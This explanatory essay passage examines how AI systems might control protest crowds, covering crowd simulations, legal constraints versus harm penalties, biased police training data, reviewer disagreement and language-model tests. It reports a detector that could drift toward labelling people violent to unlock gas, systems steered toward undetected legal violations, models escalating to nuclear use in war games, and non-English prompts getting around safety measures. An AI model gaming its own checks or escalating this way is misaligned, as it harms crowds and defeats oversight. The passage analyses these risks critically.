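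One of their results is a reason for police not to stay away altogether. When a fifth of the crowd were agitators from the start, late arrival by the police raised the average number of aggressive acts by protesters from about 2.5 to about 15, and by police from about 10 to about 50. But the researchers can't say which settings match a real protest, and they ask police to release data that would help.

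The same controller could therefore learn to send more officers in one simulation and to tolerate more disorder in another. Engineers could test controllers in both simulations and reject any that perform well only under one theory of crowds. These tests would show how much a controller depends on the guessed value of *j*, though they wouldn't reveal the true value.

WRENCH is more detailed than either of these. *Toward Better Management of Potentially Hostile Crowds* (Aros, Baylouny and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated people with fear, anger and beliefs about the security forces' legitimacy. If a weapon seems too severe for the behaviour of the people it hits, those who see or hear about it may become angry or afraid and think the force unjust. The user also has to decide how the guards interpret ambiguous behaviour. In a later version, a "nurturing" guard assumes the least hostility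 that fits what someone is doing, and a "repressive" guard assumes the most. Choosing between them comes close to choosing a policing model, and it is better for someone to make that choice openly than for a programmer to hide it in the code.

The researchers varied 21 settings to see which mattered most. The crowd's final hostility depended most on how much weaker a weapon's effect is on people who witness it than on people it hits, which alone explained almost 26% of the variation. This setting matters so much because one person may be hit while hundreds watch, and the onlookers' reaction also determines the outcome in the gas example. The researchers still needed a realistic value for it from the literature, and in 2021 they had not yet checked the simulation against real crowds.

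A later experiment with WRENCH shows how the choice of measurement can change which weapon looks best. In *Computer Simulation in the Acquisition Life Cycle using the WRENCH Simulation Model*, Aros, Rendon and Treece (2025) simulated guards defending a compound with one of four hypothetical heat-beam weapons, which cause pain by heating the skin, or with their voices alone. Across 13,500 runs, guards using one of the weapons let in the fewest intruders, an average of 24.8, compared with 27.4 to 29.6 for the other options. The same weapon also increased the crowd's hostility the most.

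That weapon would be the first choice of a buyer who counted only intruders and the last choice of one who measured hostility. With protest crowds, it and one other weapon raised hostility by 138% more, on average, than the remaining three options, which included voices alone. The researchers recommend looking at several measurements before calling any option the best. They say WRENCH is meant to compare options, not to predict particular events.

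### Legal limits as constraints

Since nobody knows the joining rate, a department might try to make its system cautious by adding a penalty for harm. Suppose the forecast is that only 1% of the remaining peaceful people would join the violence after police use gas. Gas would then leave about 15 violent people and talking would leave about 25, but gas would also drive out 490 peaceful people. If the department adds a penalty equivalent to *w* violent people for each peaceful person driven out, the score for gas becomes 14.9 + 490*w*.

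If *w* is 0.05, gas scores about 39 and the system talks to the crowd. If *w* is 0.01, gas scores about 20 and the system uses it. The switch comes at about 0.02, where removing one violent person justifies driving out 50 peaceful people. An engineer could set that weight in an afternoon, though few councils would vote for it in public.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a forecast of enough violence can outweigh any finite penalty. With *w* at 0.05, the system would still use gas if it expected talking to end with 60 violent people. Such forecasts are least reliable in unusual and chaotic scenes, where police are also most likely to want to use force.

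A system with a penalty for harm chooses the action *a* with the highest *U*(*a*) − *λH*(*a*), where *U* is the benefit, *H* the harm and *λ* the weight given to harm. A system with a constraint first removes every action that breaks a legal limit, then chooses the one with the highest *U*(*a*) from those left. If gas isn't lawful in this square, the constrained system won't choose it, however large the predicted benefit.

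A constraint on force fits the rule that police must justify force against each person. Under that rule, a department can't excuse an unlawful injury by showing that it made ten other people safer. A constraint is also easier to check than a penalty. An investigator can establish whether there was a warning and an open exit, but would struggle to say whether a penalty of 0.05 was correctly applied.

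There are two reasonable objections. One is that the law itself involves weighing, since force must be proportionate to the threat. The other is that a system can rarely be certain that an action is lawful. If a constraint forbade any chance of hurting a peaceful person, police couldn't walk into the crowd to make an arrest.

Both objections show that writing constraints takes judgement, but not that the machine should be free to trade them away. A council could allow gas only when there is a threat to life, people can hear a warning and two exits are open, and require an officer to confirm all three. It could also set the level of risk at which an action becomes forbidden. Setting these limits would involve trade-offs, but people who answer to the public would make them beforehand, and the system couldn't revise the limits because one evening looked dangerous.

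Constraints also must not block the separate trigger that calls officers to an assault. If they did, a victim could die even though the system had stayed within its limits.

Even a good constraint can fail if the system determines whether its conditions are met. Suppose gas is allowed only against a violent crowd, and engineers train the violence detector and the controller together to empty the square. The detector may drift towards labelling more people violent, because that makes gas available more often, and the same rule would then protect fewer people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly warns that developers who try to improve scores on legal tests may inadvertently steer systems towards violations that are hard to detect. Engineers could reduce the risk by training the detector separately and having someone outside the department test it.

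Some legal limits cannot be turned into clear rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) distinguishes the letter of the law from its spirit, and argues that inferring a law's purpose poses the same problem for a system as learning human values. A ban on metal projectiles is easy to program, but "use no more force than necessary" requires knowing what else might have worked. Constraints therefore remove some of the worst options, but the system still needs values to choose among the rest.

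### Copying police records

The easiest source of values is past police conduct. Software that learns from a department's reports and video stays close to practices the department already accepts, which is a problem if those practices are bad.

Police records show where police looked as well as what people did. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the loop that can result when police stop people from one group more often. That group fills more of the records, software learns to treat its members as more likely to offend, and police then watch them more closely. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that part of the problem is that arrest isn't a good proxy for offending.

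Protest arrests can be a very bad guide to who deserves arrest. Almost all of the LAPD's arrests at the March 2026 protest were for failing to disperse, so software trained on that evening's arrests to predict who deserves arrest would mostly learn to recognise people who hadn't left.

Learned systems can still improve on what police do now. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found predictive software fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, which concentrates officers where police have recorded crime before. But in most scenarios the software's bias also grew faster, so a system that looked better in its first year might not stay that way. The study covers where to send patrols, not how to control crowds, but it is a good reason to compare new software with present practice and to keep checking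 it.

A city could train the system only on operations like the one in Lisbon in 2004, but someone would then have to define a good operation, which brings back the original question about goals. The records would also have gaps. Police write a report when they arrest a stone-thrower, but probably not when an officer talks a young man into putting the stone down. Training data drawn from reports would therefore include many arrests and very few of those conversations.

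### Learning from people's judgements

Engineers could show people scenes from protests, ask them to rate possible responses and train software to predict the ratings, instead of training it to copy police. These reviewers don't have to be police officers, and they can judge responses that the department has never tried. But they often disagree, especially about the most important moments.

For *OmniEye* (2026), two people labelled short stretches of police body-camera video. They disagreed on 45% of the two-way labels overall, but on 10% for footage in which they noted nothing of interest and 63% for interactions between officers and the public. In a separate informal session, reviewers who focused on tactics saw no similarity between two of the recordings. Others, who were more concerned with procedure and legal risk, put the same pair in one category because both showed a driver refusing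 to cooperate at a traffic stop. Both groups had described the recordings accurately, so more careful labelling wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

A reviewer's judgment can also vary with their history with the police. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how respectful Los Angeles officers and drivers were to each other. Some reviewers had worked in law enforcement, some had been arrested or imprisoned, and others had neither background. A reviewer's group predicted their ratings, while age, gender and race had no significant effect of their own.

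Some of the differences were unexpected. Reviewers with a police background gave drivers an average of 3.97 for respect, compared with 3.65 from residents with no police background and no arrests, though the reviewers didn't all rate the same stops. There were only 27 reviewers, of whom five had police experience and two had been arrested or imprisoned. With only two people in a group, it is hard to tell the group's views from their personalities.

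Golazizian and colleagues' software predicts how a particular kind of reviewer would rate a stop and why, rather than averaging across reviewers who disagree. A commander could use something similar to learn that an order which sounds polite to officers sounds insulting to the people receiving it. But before a system can act by itself, somebody has to decide how much each group's judgment counts.

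The mix of reviewers a department recruits can determine which policing model the system encodes, without anyone openly choosing one. Suppose police reviewers rate a proposed use of gas 4 out of 5, protesters rate it 2, and the system acts on any average above 3. If the department recruits 20 police reviewers and 5 protesters, the average is 3.6 and the system uses the gas. If it recruits 5 police reviewers and 20 protesters, the average is 2.4 and the system doesn't, even though each group's ratings are the same.

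The department could instead require every group to accept an action. This would protect small groups from being outvoted, but it could leave the system with no acceptable action while someone was being attacked. It would be better to settle such cases in advance through public discussion than to let the outcome depend on who answered an advertisement for reviewers.

Ratings also can't replace facts about how crowds behave. People can say how many interrupted protests they would accept to prevent a serious injury, but they can't tell the system whether 1% or 10% of the crowd would join in after police use gas. A reviewer who guesses wrong may approve an action that causes the harm they wanted to avoid.

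### Giving a language model a written policy

A city could also write down its values and have a language model apply them. Testing can show whether the model follows them well, but most existing tests cover other kinds of police work or conflict.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 75 questions drawn from Korean police manuals. The models' average scores ranged from 2.69 to 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for answers taken from the manuals. The models' answers were readable and mostly harmless, but often wrong on facts and numbers. The researchers warn that following such answers could lead to unlawful arrests.

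These scores are weak evidence of what a system could do now. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and none of the three models could consult the manuals while answering, whereas a drone's software would have access to the policy. The test's design will stay relevant for longer. The right answers came from police manuals, so a model scored well by agreeing with the police. If a force that practised strategic incapacitation wrote a protest version of the test, the answers that followed that approach would score highest.

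Lee and colleagues intend local police experts to write new reference answers for each country. For protests, dialogue officers, lawyers and organisers could write some of them too. People would also need to do much of the marking, because a language model's marks correlated only moderately with those of police experts (0.32 to 0.56) on the five measures the researchers kept.

Research elsewhere concentrates on office work. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) list 15 policing tasks that language models could do in England and Wales and 17 risks, with more than 40 examples of how these risks could affect a criminal case. They expect that agreed good practice could reduce many of them. A mistake in a case file is serious, but a lawyer may catch it months later, whereas firing gas into a crowd cannot be undone.

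The closest tests of whether language models escalate a conflict are simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none accommodated the opponent or withdrew. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. A countdown to dispersal is also a deadline, so it would be worth testing whether a model becomes harsher towards a crowd as the deadline approaches.

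The comparison shouldn't go much further than that, because the models were playing a game that one side had to win, and backing down often meant losing. A protest can end without either side losing, and the model could be given a written policy that says so. Still, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Over a simulated 14-day crisis, five models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war, and none of them de-escalated. In another test the paper describes, models differed greatly, with Llama 3.1 8B escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching model suppliers could therefore change how a department polices protests.

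By contrast, models facing international disputes in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) chose to escalate in only 1 of more than 700 valid decisions. In a championship scenario from the same study, models took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when the choice was described in terms of losses. Language models evidently don't have a fixed tendency to escalate, and how a situation is described can strongly affect their choices. A model might treat the same twenty people differently if the operator's software called them "rioters" instead of "protesters".

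The language a policy is written in could also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether models show more restraint when prompted in a different language. It cites earlier findings that Arabic and English prompts produce different value judgements, and that prompts in languages other than English can get around safety measures. Police in Tirana or Haryana couldn't assume that a policy tested in English would work the same way in Albanian or Hindi.

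A department could check all this before buying a system. It could give the model the same facts and policy many times, varying only whether there is a countdown, whether the text is in the local language or English, and whether the crowd is described in neutral or hostile words. If the answer switched between talking to the crowd and using gas, the department would know it couldn't rely on the written policy to control the system.
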